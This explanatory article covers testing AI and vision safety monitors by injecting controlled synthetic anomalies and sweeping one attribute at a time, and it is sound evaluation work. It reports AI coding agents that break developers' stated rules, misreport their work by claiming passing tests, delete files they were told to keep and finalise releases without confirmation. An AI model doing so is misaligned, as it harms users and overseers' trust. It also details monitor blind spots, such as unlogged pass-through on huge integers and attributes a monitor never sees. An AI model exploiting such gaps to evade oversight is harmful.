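# Testing safety monitors with controlled families of synthetic anomalies

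## What a monitor is and what a controlled sweep measures

A safety monitor is a classifier, a rule set or a model that reads another system's inputs, outputs or actions and flags the ones that look like failures. Testers can show a monitor some failures and count how many it flags, but real failures are scarce, and an overall count can hide a kind of failure that the monitor almost never catches. So testers often plant artificial failures in normal material. The more careful ones run a controlled sweep, changing a single attribute of the planted failure at a time to find out where detection stops working.

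### Three monitors

A car's vision software, for example, recognises a fixed list of things in the camera image, such as road, pedestrians and traffic signs. The monitor has to pick out objects that are not on the list, such as a mattress or a cow, and it usually gives every pixel an anomaly score. *Road-Aware Anomaly Segmentation with Query-Guided Polygons and CLIP in Autonomous Driving* (2026) shows these scores as a heatmap over the photograph, with red where the scene looks abnormal and blue where it looks ordinary.

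The equivalent monitor for a chatbot is a text classifier that reads what the user asks or what the chatbot answers, and blocks the exchange if the content looks dangerous. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes such classifiers, which defend against jailbreaks (prompts that get a model past its refusals). *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) describes a later production version and gives its refusal rates on live traffic.

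The third monitor is a language model that reads an AI agent's transcripts. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes in detail one such monitor for Claude Code, a programming agent that runs commands on a user's computer. In the past, Anthropic's agents have deleted remote code branches after misreading an instruction and tried to migrate a production database. In auto mode, the monitor reads the user's messages and the agent's commands, and decides whether the next risky command may run. It does not see the agent's explanations, so the agent cannot use them to persuade it to allow a bad command. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, this monitor is now on by default in several subscription plans.

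### Thresholds, misses and false alarms

Most monitors produce a score, and someone has to choose the alarm threshold, the score above which the monitor flags a case. Some papers reverse the scale. In *Online Safety Monitoring for LLMs* (2026), a low score means danger, so the alarm goes off below the threshold. A monitor that answers only yes or no has no visible threshold, but prompting it to err on the side of blocking has much the same effect as lowering one.

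The threshold determines two error rates. The miss rate is the share of anomalous cases that the monitor doesn't flag, and the detection rate is the share that it does. The false alarm rate is the share of clean cases that the monitor flags. Other names are common. Anthropic uses the terms false-negative rate and false-positive rate. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), on vision-based aircraft landing, uses "Residual Hazard" for the dangerous images that the monitor accepts and "Availability Cost" for the safe images that it rejects.

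A monitor's miss rate and false-alarm rate mean little separately, because a monitor that flags every action misses nothing but is useless. In Anthropic's tests, a fast first filter missed 6.6% of real dangerous actions and raised false alarms on 8.5% of ordinary ones. Adding a slower second stage, which reconsiders whatever the first one flags, cut the false-alarm rate to 0.4% but raised the miss rate to 17%. A comparison of detection rates on two kinds of anomaly must therefore use the same threshold for both, or part of the difference may come from the threshold.

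The false alarm rate also depends on which clean cases the tester chooses. The classifiers in *Constitutional Classifiers* wrongly flagged 1.50% of the questions in one chemistry set and 26.05% in a more specialised one.

Plain accuracy, the share of all cases that the monitor gets right, is a worse measure than either rate. Suppose 10 of 10,000 actions are dangerous. A monitor that never raises an alarm is 99.9% accurate. *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* (2026) points out that when most records are harmless, a predictor of agent risk can miss much of the risk and still have high accuracy, because it judges the harmless records correctly.

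### How a good average hides a blind spot

Reporting the detection rate instead of accuracy helps, but it's still an average. Say a tester has ten groups of anomalies with 100 cases in each, and the monitor catches 99 cases in each of nine groups but only 9 in the tenth. It catches 900 of the 1,000 cases, a detection rate of 90%, but 91 of the 100 misses are in the tenth group.

The 90% also depends partly on the mix of failures in the test set, where the tester happened to give every group the same weight. If the hard group made up half of the failures in actual use, the same monitor would catch 54% of all failures, and if it made up 1%, the monitor would catch about 98%. Because the average changes with the mix even when the monitor doesn't, it should be reported together with the mix.

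In real results too, a good overall score can hide failure on one type of case. *BoardSafety* (2026) tested six language models on whether an operation would be safe for a particular electronics board. The models scored between 66.4% and 84.1% on clear violations, but between 0% and 19.5% when the question left out information needed for a verdict. Gemma-3-12B scored 69.13% overall but got only 8 of the 41 incomplete cases right. *ROD-Dataset* (2026), which covers obstacle warnings for visually impaired pedestrians, reports results for each class for the same reason. People and cars make up 36.2% of its test objects, so a detector could do well overall and miss every fire hydrant.

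The best-known example comes from medicine. *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019) examines a model that looks for pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. The paper reports AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen sick case gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, where 0.5 is guessing. The model's AUC was 0.87 overall, 0.94 on patients who already had a chest drain (the tube that treats the condition), and 0.77 on patients without one. Four in five of the test cases had a drain, so the overall figure mostly reflected patients already in treatment and hid the model's worse performance on untreated patients, whose lives were in danger.

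### Why testers plant the failures themselves

A radiologist found the chest-drain problem by examining the model's mistakes. That works if there are enough mistakes to examine, and for most safety monitors there aren't. If one action in 100,000 is dangerous, a tester who wants 100 dangerous actions has to search about ten million. Anthropic had 10,000 ordinary actions to test on but only 52 real dangerous ones, because the agent had to attempt each one in a real session and somebody had to capture and label it. Test examples are also scarce for road cameras. *Training-Free Out-Of-Distribution Segmentation With Foundation Models* (2025) reports that RoadAnomaly, a public test set, has 60 images of objects outside the 19 standard street-scene classes.

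Real failures also come without labels. *How to spot outliers* (2026) describes a production dataset from financial risk systems that had no verified failures, so testing a detector on it required injecting anomalies. Even a labeled collection is biased. Anthropic's 52 actions came from sessions where an employee refused the action or somebody flagged it later, so the set excludes dangerous actions that nobody noticed, and those may well be the ones a monitor would also miss.

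Steinbuss and Böhm (2020), in *Generating Artificial Outliers in the Absence of Genuine Ones*, point out that a case can deviate from normal in infinitely many ways. A small set of real failures also contains a few of these ways in unknown proportions, and a monitor's detection rate on the set combines its performance on all of them.

An injected anomaly is an artificial fault or harmful act that the tester places in otherwise normal material, so the tester knows from the start that it is there and where it is. The normal material, such as a photograph of an empty road, a harmless conversation, or a transcript of an agent doing its job, is called the host. The clean twin is the same host without the anomaly. If the monitor flags both versions, it may be reacting to something in the host, so the alarm is poor evidence that it detected the anomaly. *EAST* (2026) injects faults into simulated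 runs of embodied AI. It made 1,600 runs with a fault and, as a control of this sort, 1,600 runs with a dummy injection that changed nothing. None of the dummy runs produced a false report of a safety failure.

An anomaly family is a set of injected anomalies made by one procedure that differ only in stated attributes. Each attribute the tester varies is an axis, and each setting of it is a level. *Robust Logical Anomaly Detection under Capture Shifts via Synthetic Anomalies* (2026) uses an AI image editor to turn one pin red, blue or green in photographs of a box with one yellow pushpin in each compartment. These edits form a family with one axis, colour, and three levels. Other edits remove or enlarge a pin, which would start new axes.

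A one-at-a-time sweep varies one attribute of the injected anomaly and keeps every other attribute at its baseline. This gives a detection rate for each level of that attribute, and plotting the rates produces a sensitivity curve. *Trajectory Guard* (2026) inserts one, two or three invalid steps into good agent transcripts, but it draws the number at random and also varies the kind of step. This produces a test set with known answers, but not a sweep. To measure how the number of invalid steps affects detection, a tester would have to insert one, two and three steps of the same kind into the same transcripts.

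### Changing an attribute versus sorting by it

An easier way to get a detection rate for each level is to sort existing cases by the attribute and compare the groups. *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications* (2025) describes sorting by recorded details such as a patient's age or sex as current standard practice. However, other attributes change along with the one used for sorting.

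Suppose a road monitor detects 95% of unknown objects in daylight and 45% at dusk, whatever their size. In the existing photographs, 70% of the small objects appear at dusk, but only 10% of the large ones do. Sorting by size therefore gives a detection rate of 60% for small objects and 90% for large ones. The difference comes entirely from the lighting, but the engineers conclude that the monitor has trouble with small objects and collect more pictures of them. A sweep would put the same object into the same photographs at several sizes, and the detection rate would stay the same.

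Balakrishnan, Xiong and colleagues (2020), in *Towards causal benchmarking of bias in face analysis algorithms*, used both methods to test software that guesses gender from a photograph, and got different answers. On portraits of members of six national parliaments, the software made the most errors on dark-skinned women, which suggests that skin tone is the cause. But skin tone and hair length were correlated in those portraits, because almost none of the light-skinned women had short hair. The team then generated 1,000 sets of eight artificial faces, covering every combination of lighter or darker skin, shorter or longer hair, and male or female appearance, while keeping the rest of the face as constant as the generator allowed. Human raters recorded how each face actually looked. In these matched faces, skin tone had no consistent effect on errors, while shorter hair raised the error rate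 for women.

This result does not clear the software, because its errors on dark-skinned women in the parliamentary portraits were real. Sorting real cases is the right way to find out who gets worse service from a system. The disagreement is about what caused the errors, and so about what to fix. The result also does not carry over to other software. *Benchmarking Algorithmic Bias in Face Recognition* (Liang, Perona and Balakrishnan, 2023) applied a controlled method to three face recognition models and did find lower accuracy for Black and East Asian faces.

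The same distinction matters for agent transcripts. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) notes that most methods for explaining an agent's failure work from recorded runs, and that association alone cannot show whether changing a suspected step would change the outcome. To find out, someone has to edit the step and rerun everything after it, which takes substantial resources and can be impossible if the agent's actions are irreversible.

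An effect can be attributed to the edited feature only if the edit changes nothing else. In the face study, shortening the hair also made faces look more masculine until the team corrected for it. Even when results on artificial anomalies are clear, real failures may not resemble those anomalies.

### Two early benchmarks

The idea of building anomalies to specification is older than any of the three monitors above. Emmott, Das and colleagues (2015), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Anomaly Detection Problem*, started from 19 public datasets of numerical records, treated part of each as normal and drew the anomalies from the rest. They then controlled four attributes separately:

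- how frequent the anomalies were, from 0.1% to 10% of the data
- how hard they were to tell from normal points
- whether they were clustered or scattered
- how many irrelevant features the data contained

Each attribute had set levels and a control setting without the constraint. The team combined these settings to make 25,685 test sets and ran eight detectors on them. The detectors' ranking changed with the levels. Isolation Forest, which looks for points that random splits of the data quickly isolate, ranked fourth with no irrelevant features added and first with many. A buyer who saw only one of these rankings would pick the wrong detector for the other situation.

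*ADBench* (Han, Hu and colleagues, 2022) compared 30 detectors on 57 datasets. It also tested each type of anomaly separately, because public datasets mix the types. For this test, the researchers fitted a statistical model to the normal records, discarded the original anomalies, and generated four new kinds: local (odd compared with their neighbours), global (far from all other records), clustered, and dependency (breaking the usual relations between features). No unsupervised detector did well on all four. Local Outlier Factor, which compares each point with its neighbourhood, was best on local anomalies and poor on clustered ones.

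Both benchmarks, now of historical interest, tested detectors of anomalous rows in tables, and some of the attributes they varied do not carry over to safety monitors. For example, the frequency of anomalies matters to a detector that learns from the contaminated data, but it cannot change the score that a fixed monitor gives to a single photograph. The practice of deliberately setting an attribute and reporting results for each level does carry over.

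To test a present-day monitor, the tester first chooses which attributes to vary and builds anomalies that differ in only one of them. The tester then estimates detection rates and runs the sweeps, which look rather different for images, text and agent transcripts. After that, the tester varies attributes in combination, compares the results with whatever real failures are available, and records which failures the monitor has been shown to detect.

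## Choosing which attributes to vary

An object lying on a road has a size, a colour, a texture, a distance from the camera and many other attributes, and a sweep covers only the ones the tester chose. Each extra attribute also costs money, because the tester has to build and check a new set of anomalies for it. Candidates can come from records of real failures, a structured hazard analysis, the monitor's design, and the ways the monitored system's behaviour can vary. These sources overlap little, so it's worth collecting candidates from all of them before cutting the list.

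### Records of real failures

The obvious starting point is failures that have already happened. In *How Coding Agents Fail Their Users*, Tang, Chen and colleagues (2026) analysed 20,574 real sessions between developers and programming agents. More than a quarter came from *SWE-chat*, a public dataset by Baumann and colleagues (2026), and the rest from chat histories that developers had published on GitHub. A language model identified episodes in which the developer corrected the agent or objected to what it did, and a second pass removed claims that the conversation didn't support, leaving 16,118 episodes. Two experts checked 200 of these and judged 93% to be genuine.

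| What the agent did | Share of episodes |
|---|---|
| Broke a rule that the developer had stated | 38.33% |
| Misread what the developer wanted | 26.95% |
| Misreported its own work | 22.58% |
| Wrote faulty code | 17.82% |
| Misdiagnosed the technical problem | 11.56% |
| Did more than the developer asked for | 10.20% |
| Got a command or tool call wrong | 2.87% |

An episode can have several labels, so the shares add up to more than 100%. The first row means that agents broke a rule in 38% of episodes, not 38% of sessions. Between February 2025 and April 2026, misbehaviour became rarer per developer message, but broken rules and false reports made up a growing share of it.

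The tester can turn both of these growing categories into axes. For broken rules, the tester can vary the number of turns between the rule and the command that breaks it. For example, the developer asks the agent to keep an old configuration file, and the agent deletes it 2, 20 or 100 turns later. The real sessions include agents that deleted something the developer had asked them to preserve. For false reports, the tester can vary how plainly the transcript contradicts the report. The agent always announces that all tests pass, while the transcript shows failed tests, test output that breaks off before the result, or no test run.

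The sessions also give some idea of how much harm the agents did. In 90.50% of episodes the developer lost only time and trust, and in 8.44% the agent did damage that was easy to reverse. Only 11 episodes involved damage that was hard to reverse. In most of those, the agent crossed an explicit limit on what it was allowed to do, for example by finalising a release without confirmation. The severity labels are rough, since the model that assigned them agreed with the experts on only 64% of a sample. Some of the least harmful episodes were also near misses, where the developer stepped in before the error spread, and a monitor has to catch the same errors when nobody is watching.

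Like Anthropic's 52 dangerous actions, these records contain only failures that somebody noticed and objected to. A developer who quietly fixes a small bug leaves no record of it, but people tend to complain about a broken rule, so the table probably overstates how common broken rules are relative to faulty code.

### Guide words

A hazard analysis can find attributes that have never caused a recorded failure. *CV-HAZOP* (Zendel, Murschitz and colleagues, 2015) applies hazard and operability analysis (HAZOP), a method used in the chemical industry, to computer vision.

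They first divided the path from the scene to the software's answer into seven parts: the light sources, the medium that the light crosses, a single object, several objects together, the camera's optics, its electronics, and the algorithm. They gave each part a set of parameters, such as the transparency of the medium, for a total of 52. Then they combined every parameter with each of 17 guide words, which are short prompts for imagining a deviation: "no", "more", "less", "part of", "reverse", "faster" and so on. For each of the 884 combinations, the analysts wrote down what it could mean, what would follow from it, and how that could hurt the system. One row of the result looks like this, slightly reworded:

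| Part and parameter | Guide word | Meaning | Consequence | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object, texture | No | The object has no texture | It looks uniform | The software can't reliably match points between images |

The hazard in this row affects stereo vision, which measures distance by finding the same point in two pictures taken side by side. This is difficult on a blank white surface, where every point looks like its neighbours. To test a road monitor for this hazard, a tester could vary the surface pattern by injecting the same mattress with bold stripes, faint stripes and no stripes.

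Zendel, Murschitz and Humenberger report that nine experts worked on the analysis over one year and produced 947 entries, more than the number of combinations, because one combination can have several meanings. Six experts then judged 289 of the entries relevant to stereo vision and found 34, 57 and 76 of these in three popular test sets, so even the best set contained only about a quarter of the relevant hazards. The test sets largely lacked effects of the medium, the sensor and several interacting light sources.

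The hazards seem to matter. Zendel and colleagues ran six stereo algorithms on the three test sets, and in every case the error rate in the areas that the experts had marked as hazardous was 1.05 to 2.23 times the rate for the whole images. They compared existing areas without varying anything, so the marked areas may also be difficult for other reasons.

Guide words work for transcripts as well. If the parameter is the user's approval of a risky command, "no" gives a command that nobody approved, "part of" gives an approval that covers one of two deletions, "late" gives an approval that arrives after the command has run, and "other than" gives an approval of a different command. However, the method produces a very long list of anomalies without estimates of how often each one occurs, and it still depends on what the experts can imagine, even with the guide words as prompts.

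### What the monitor reads

Some attributes matter only because of how the monitor works, and an incident log is unlikely to suggest them. *One Policy, Four Interception Points* (Shaw, 2026) tested Oathpost, Shaw's own system for checking an agent's tool calls against the operator's policy. The check can be placed at four points, including a hook that runs before each tool call a programming agent makes. All four are supposed to send the call to the same decision component.

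Shaw generated 1,360 cases with awkward inputs, including huge integers, negative zero, look-alike letters and deep nesting. Five of them exposed a defect in the hook. The policy limited searches to 100 results. If the agent asked for 2<sup>53</sup> results or more (about nine quadrillion), the hook failed to write out the number, treated the input as too large, and never called the decision component. In a strict session, it refused the call without recording a decision. In a session with the default setting, it let the call through, and only a counter went up. The hand-written test cases missed the defect because none contained such a large integer.

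Some attributes are also not worth varying because the monitor doesn't receive them. With Shaw's test programs, the hook could not represent 77% of the cases, mostly because the programs gave it no network destination. A rule that permits only certain destinations doesn't apply to a call that arrives without one, so the call goes through. Varying the destination here would give the same result every time, so it is better to record a blind spot and vary another attribute. Likewise, Anthropic's monitor for Claude Code doesn't receive the agent's explanations, so the wording of a false report to the user can't change its verdict.

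This approach requires access to the monitor's design. It also works less well when the monitor is a language model, because testers can't find a model's weak spots by reading its code. They can list the monitor's inputs, length limits and instructions, but have to guess the rest.

### How the watched system can differ

Xu and Tao (2026), in *Discriminating Fixture Coverage in Agent-Infrastructure Verification Suites*, show what happens when test inputs leave out some of the ways the watched system can behave. They studied a suite of automated checks for the part of a chat interface that rebuilds a conversation from incoming events. Events can arrive twice, late or in the wrong order, and an event from one session must not end up in another. Each check feeds the software a fixed input, called a fixture, and looks at the result.

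People usually validate such a suite by running it on a version of the software they believe is correct and one they know is broken. This suite passed that test, since the correct version passed all eleven checks and a version with every fault built in failed eight. But when Xu and Tao removed only the mechanism that discards repeated events from the correct version, the software still passed all eleven checks. The repeated events in the fixtures carried sequence numbers, so a second mechanism, which rejects events with old numbers, discarded them anyway. Even without the second mechanism, each repeat would only have overwritten a message with an identical copy.

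Xu and Tao added a twelfth check for this fault, froze the suite, and recorded its hash so that any later change could be detected. They then obtained ten more faults from an outsider who had read a description of the system and the titles of the checks but had not seen the fixtures. The suite caught five of the ten.

To find out why it missed the others, they replayed every fixture on the correct and faulty versions and compared the internal state after each step. Three faults had never been active. One of these made the software ignore capital letters when comparing session names, but no fixture contained two names that differed only in capitals. Stricter checks on the same fixtures would not have helped, because there was no difference to detect. The other two faults changed the internal state, but not anything the checks could observe. One of them cut the software's memory of past events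 to a single event, which matters only if an old event returns after a different one, and no fixture included that sequence.

Xu and Tao then listed seven ways inputs could differ. They noted which of these the fixtures left out and which missed fault each omission should explain.

| Input dimension | Covered? | Missed fault that the gap should explain |
|---|---|---|
| Event overwrites a message or adds to it | Yes | |
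| Event has a sequence number or has none | Yes | |
| Event concerns a message or the agent's run | No | Software discards repeats only for messages |
| Repeat comes at once or after another event | No | Software remembers only one event |
| Session names differ clearly or only in capitals | No | Software ignores capitals |
| Status update has an older or an equal version number | No | Equal version overwrites a final status |
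| Acknowledgement comes before or after the event | No | Acknowledgement overwrites a fuller status |

After registering these predictions, Xu and Tao added one test for each uncovered dimension, reusing the pass criteria of the existing checks. The test they had predicted caught each of the five faults, and the correct version still passed every test.

The suite now caught all ten faults, which confirms Xu and Tao's diagnosis and shows that the repair worked. It isn't a new estimate of the suite's detection rate, because they had worked out the dimensions by examining the five faults it had missed. To learn how many new faults the repaired suite would catch, they would have to freeze it again and get faults from somebody who hadn't seen the first ten. Even the original five out of ten reflects what a determined reader could get past the suite, and its detection rate for ordinary faults may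 be quite different.

In a sweep, a transcript monitor can miss a planted fault because the fault was never triggered or because its effects don't appear in the transcript. Suppose the fault makes an agent ignore capitals in account names, so that it confuses "alice" with "Alice". A test with accounts named "alice" and "bob" will never trigger it. If the confusion does occur but affects only a database that the transcript doesn't show, no transcript monitor could flag it. Neither miss reveals a weakness in how the monitor evaluates the transcript.

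Xu and Tao could derive their dimensions from the program's control flow. A language model has no such code, but an agent built on one has a known set of tools, so a tester can list the sensible ways to combine them. *Who Tests the Testers?* (Chen, Yan and colleagues, 2026) automates this with a system called SafeAudit. A language model lists sequences of tool calls and the step where each could go wrong, then writes matching requests from many kinds of user. In one example, the user wants to forward financial results to the billing head. The contact search returns an employee and an external contractor, and the agent sends the confidential file to the contractor.

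To see what existing benchmarks leave out, Chen and colleagues turned each benchmark's cases into short safety rules, gave the rules to the agent, and counted the generated cases in which it still acted unsafely. Across three benchmarks and twelve environments, they report an overall rate of more than 20%, with individual results from 5.6% to 78.0% depending on the environment and the model. Stronger models did much better. In the four environments where they tested both, GPT-4o-mini still acted unsafely in 51.8% to 69.6% of cases and GPT-5 in 7.6% to 13.4%. Presumably the weaker model sometimes failed to follow a rule that covered the case, so part of the 20% is due to the agent rather than a gap in the benchmark.

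A second comparison is more useful for choosing axes. Chen and colleagues labelled every case by how the error enters (for example, through an ambiguous search result or outdated information), the step at which it happens, and what distinguishes the right action from the wrong one. In most environments, more than half of the remaining unsafe cases had a combination of labels absent from the benchmark. All three labels can serve as axes. However, SafeAudit tests agents, so its results don't show which of these cases a monitor would miss.

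### Ranking the candidates

The list of candidate attributes is now far too long. One way to shorten it is to score each candidate on how often this kind of failure happens, how much harm follows if the monitor misses it, whether there is reason to think the attribute affects this particular monitor, and whether the tester can vary it while keeping everything else the same.

The scores below are judgements on a scale from 0 to 3, and they assume that the monitor works like the one for Claude Code. For frequency, 3 means that the related misbehaviour appears in more than 20% of the episodes that Tang and colleagues found, and 2 means that it appears in 5% to 20% of them or that its frequency is unknown. For harm, 3 means damage that is hard to undo, and 2 means repairable damage. For effect, 2 means that an effect is plausible, 1 means no particular reason to expect one, and 0 means that the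 monitor never receives the attribute.

| Candidate axis | Frequency | Harm | Effect | Varies alone | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Turns between the user's rule and the command that breaks it | 3 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 36 |
| Similarity between the right target and the wrong one | 2 | 3 | 2 | 3 | 36 |
| Size of an integer in a command | 2 | 2 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Amount of work beyond the request | 2 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 8 |
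| Step at which the error enters | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| How plainly the transcript contradicts a false report | 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 |

The first axis, how early the rule appears in the transcript, is a good choice because agents often break rules and because most of the hard-to-reverse damage came from agents that ignored explicit limits. The tester can move the rule earlier while keeping the total length fixed. The second axis is how closely the wrong target's name resembles the right one. For example, an agent that should clear a database called "orders-test" instead clears "payroll-main", "orders-main" or "orders-test2". Nobody knows how common this mistake is, but the tester only has to change one name to vary it.

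Work beyond the request is harder to vary alone, because more of it also means more commands and a longer transcript. False reports are among the most common misbehaviours in the records, but they score zero because they aren't in this monitor's input. They would be a strong candidate for a monitor that reads the agent's messages. The integer axis would also rank higher for the hook in Oathpost, where its effect would score 3 and the product of its scores would be 36.

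Multiplying such coarse scores is crude, so it's worth checking whether one doubtful judgement could change the ranking. Here, changing any single score by one point leaves the same two axes on top. The product can also give a low rank to a failure that is disastrous but extremely rare, so a tester may want to reserve a place for the worst harm whatever its total. The ranking treats each axis separately, so it can't identify attributes that matter only in combination. Only a comparison with real misses can show whether the top-ranked axes were the right ones to vary.

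### Who writes the list of faults

Shaw also measured how well Oathpost's test suite detects faults. The suite flagged all 2,660 pairings of a test case and an injected fault in which the fault could make a difference. But the faults came from the suite's own self-test. When Shaw made 149 small changes to the source code at three of the interception points, the suite missed 73. Some didn't alter the software's behaviour, so no test could have detected them. Others revealed gaps in the suite. For example, a change could delete the field that records on whose authority a call is made, and the suite's packaged cases would still pass.

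The perfect score is circular because one person produced the system, the tests and the fault list. When the people who write the checks also list the faults, the list contains the faults they thought of checking for. Shaw acknowledges this and recommends repeating the experiment with fault lists written by other people.

A tester who has never thought of a weakness will leave it off the list of axes, or give it a low score for plausible effect. The remedy is to freeze the monitor and then ask outsiders for axes, as Xu and Tao did for faults. The outsiders need to know what the watched system does and what the monitor should catch, but they shouldn't see the existing test cases. The tester should then run at least some of the outsiders' axes, regardless of how they rank. A language model can also suggest axes with little effort from the tester, as in SafeAudit, but if the monitor runs on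 the same model, the two may well overlook the same things.

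## Building anomalies that differ in one attribute

To find out how strong a fault must be before a monitor detects it, a tester needs cases that differ only in the fault's strength. Reinforcement learning is convenient for this because a policy, a program that learns by trial and error to control something, is usually trained in a simulator that can repeat the same run exactly.

*OOD-RL-Bench* (Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew, 2026) tested eight detectors on LunarLander, a simple game in which the policy lands a spacecraft by firing its engines. A trajectory is the record of one run. For each step, it contains eight readings (the lander's position, velocity, tilt and rotation, and whether each leg touches the ground) and the policy's choice among four actions.

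### The construction, step by step

1. Pick the hosts, which are normal runs with a place for the fault. Some faults fit very few hosts. Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *CatchBench*, wanted to make agents use outdated information in 660 recorded runs, but found only 16 suitable places, all in 6 of the runs.
2. Make the clean twin by running the same policy with the same random seed and no fault.
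3. Inject the fault at a known moment. In LunarLander this was step 166 of up to 500.
4. Vary one attribute. Make more copies at other levels, with the same seed, the same starting step and the same type of fault.
5. Check that nothing else moved. Each copy should match its clean twin exactly up to the fault, and a fault of strength zero should reproduce the entire clean run.
6. Freeze the set before running the monitor. *EAST*, the study of faults in simulated robots, fixes every fault setting, random seed and the order of the tests in advance, so early results can't influence later tests.

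The check in step 5 can be very strict in a simulator. *ChemWorld* (2026), a simulated chemistry laboratory for AI agents, changes one hidden law and verifies that nine public components, including the instruments and the scoring, stayed the same. Physical machines never run the same way twice, so *FactoryBench* (2026) matches runs approximately. It records one run without the fault and several with it, then keeps the faulty run whose sensor readings before the fault are closest to those of the clean run.

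For agents that use tools, *BLINDSPOT* (2026) calls for a safe twin that keeps a comparable task and, where possible, the same tools, and that is not much simpler. Otherwise a monitor could tell the two versions apart by their complexity.

### Editing a recording or injecting a live fault

Five of the nine fault injectors that Mittag and colleagues built edit a finished recording. They add noise to the readings, set some to zero, shuffle some in time, shift them all to a new range, or delay them. The other four act while the policy is flying. One makes an engine stick, so that the lander repeats an old action whatever the policy commands. Another multiplies every change in the lander's state by a constant, a third does this only when the main engine fires, and the fourth increases the multiplier gradually.

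The tester has to introduce a stuck engine while the lander is flying, because the fault changes every later reading as the lander drifts off course and the policy reacts. If the tester only changed the actions in a finished recording, the lander would still move as if the original engines had fired, and a monitor could detect a contradiction that no real fault would produce.

Editing a recording simulates a fault faithfully only if the fault wouldn't have affected what happened next. Even noisy readings don't always meet this condition. In the edited recordings, the policy flew with the correct readings, so the edit represents a fault only in the monitor's copy of the data. If the policy also used the broken sensor to steer the lander, the tester would have to add the noise during the flight.

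Language-model agents diverge just as quickly after a change. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) removed the action a web agent had chosen and ran the agent again. One step later, the agent chose the same action in the original and changed runs in only 28.1% of pairs. If a tester pastes a wrong command into the middle of a finished transcript, the agent would therefore probably not have taken the steps that follow it.

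One solution is to place the wrong command at the end of the transcript. This suits a monitor like the one for Claude Code, which checks a command before it runs and never receives its results. For a monitor that reads whole transcripts, *StateGuard* (2026) describes replay-then-live, a method that replays a recorded run exactly up to a chosen point, replaces one action, and lets the agents continue from there. A language model could also write each transcript from scratch, but then two transcripts are unlikely to differ in only one attribute.

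Live faults make the result harder to interpret because the faulty run and its twin drift apart. The best detector of the stuck engine on LunarLander checked only whether the lander's state was unusual, ignoring its actions. Mittag and colleagues point out that it detected where the lander ended up and didn't diagnose the engine.

### Comparing scores at the same moment

Mittag and colleagues mainly report AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, called AUC in the chest X-ray study. Here it measures how well a monitor distinguishes individual faulty steps of a run from clean ones.

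The tester still has to choose which clean steps to compare with the steps after the fault. Using the steps before the fault in the same run can make a detector look better than it is, because many detectors' scores rise during a run even if nothing goes wrong, for example because the final phase is harder to predict. One of the eight detectors, which measures how fast similar trajectories move apart, had an average AUROC of 0.901 when Mittag and colleagues compared steps after the fault with steps before it. But on clean runs, where nothing happened at step 166, it still separated the later steps from the earlier ones with an AUROC of 0.812.

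Matched-time comparison removes this drift from the evaluation by comparing the faulty run's score at each step after the fault with the clean twin's score at the same step. With this correction, the detector's AUROC fell to 0.539, barely better than guessing. A monitor in actual use has no clean twin, so a drifting score can still cause false alarms late in a run.

Mittag and colleagues then varied the severity of one fault, which multiplies every change in the lander's state by a constant. A severity of 0.10 makes each change 1.15 times as large, and 0.80 makes it 2.2 times as large. The detector predicts the next state from the current state and action, and its score is the prediction error. Each row averages 20 runs.

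| Severity | Multiplier | AUROC | False alarm rate when the detector catches 95% of faulty steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 1.15 | 0.608 | 69.5% |
| 0.20 | 1.30 | 0.714 | 56.4% |
| 0.40 | 1.60 | 0.826 | 39.7% |
| 0.60 | 1.90 | 0.882 | 28.7% |
| 0.80 | 2.20 | 0.927 | 17.0% |

Detection improves steadily, with no sharp boundary between detected and missed faults. However, AUROC measures only the ranking of scores and doesn't depend on an alarm threshold. The detector's threshold was the highest score it had given to a set of clean steps. Even with an AUROC of 0.927, it took an average of 297 steps to raise the alarm, out of the 334 that remained after the fault began.

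### A severity number is not a measured effect

A severity of 0.5 means a five-step delay for one LunarLander fault, a 40% chance of setting each reading to zero for another, and a multiplier of 1.75 for a third. Severity is an injector setting, so different faults with the same severity may not have equal effects.

Even for a single fault, raising the severity may change nothing. The delay is a whole number of steps, so severities of 0.45 and 0.50 both give five steps. While the lander is in the air, its two leg-contact readings are already zero, so setting them to zero has no effect. A higher severity can also have a weaker effect. If a robot's movements repeat, for example, a long delay may return a reading close to the current one.

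In the follow-up study *Action-Conditioned Transition Irreversibility for Out-of-Distribution Detection in Reinforcement Learning*, Mittag, Dazeley and Vamplew (2026) chose the severity levels by measuring how each fault changed the data. They used the same nine types of fault in six environments, including a simulated humanoid and a version of the video game Breakout, for a total of 54 fault-environment pairs. For each pair, they ran a pilot policy with 20 random seeds over a grid of severities and measured the fault's actual effect, such as the average difference between the faulty readings and those of the clean twin.

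They then fitted effect against severity with a monotone curve, which can rise or stay flat but never fall. Where the curve is flat, changing the severity makes no real difference. From the remaining distinct levels, they picked five tiers, at roughly 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% and 100% of the fault's largest possible effect in that environment.

The team chose the severities without using any detector, because a tester who has already seen the detectors' scores can easily end up with levels that suit a favoured one. The team also repeated the comparison of steps at matched times, now with fifteen detectors. Without that comparison, eight of them would have appeared to detect a fault in clean runs.

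Only 39 of the 54 pairs passed. In six of the other 15, strong faults made the simulation numerically unstable. In four, the effect fell as the severity rose. Three had fewer than five distinct levels, and in the last two, the action that triggers the fault was too rare or too common in clean runs. The table lists the number of environments that passed next to the best AUROC that any detector reached in the first LunarLander study.

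| Fault | Best AUROC on LunarLander | Environments that passed (of 6) |
|---|---|---|
| Noise in the readings | 0.999 | 6 |
| Readings set to zero | 0.998 | 6 |
| Readings shifted to a new range | 0.997 | 6 |
| Stuck engine | 0.919 | 6 |
| Readings shuffled in time | 0.999 | 5 |
| State changes multiplied | 0.927 | 3 |
| Multiplier that grows gradually | 0.869 | 3 |
| Delayed readings | 0.697 | 2 |
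| State changes altered for one action only | 0.636 | 2 |

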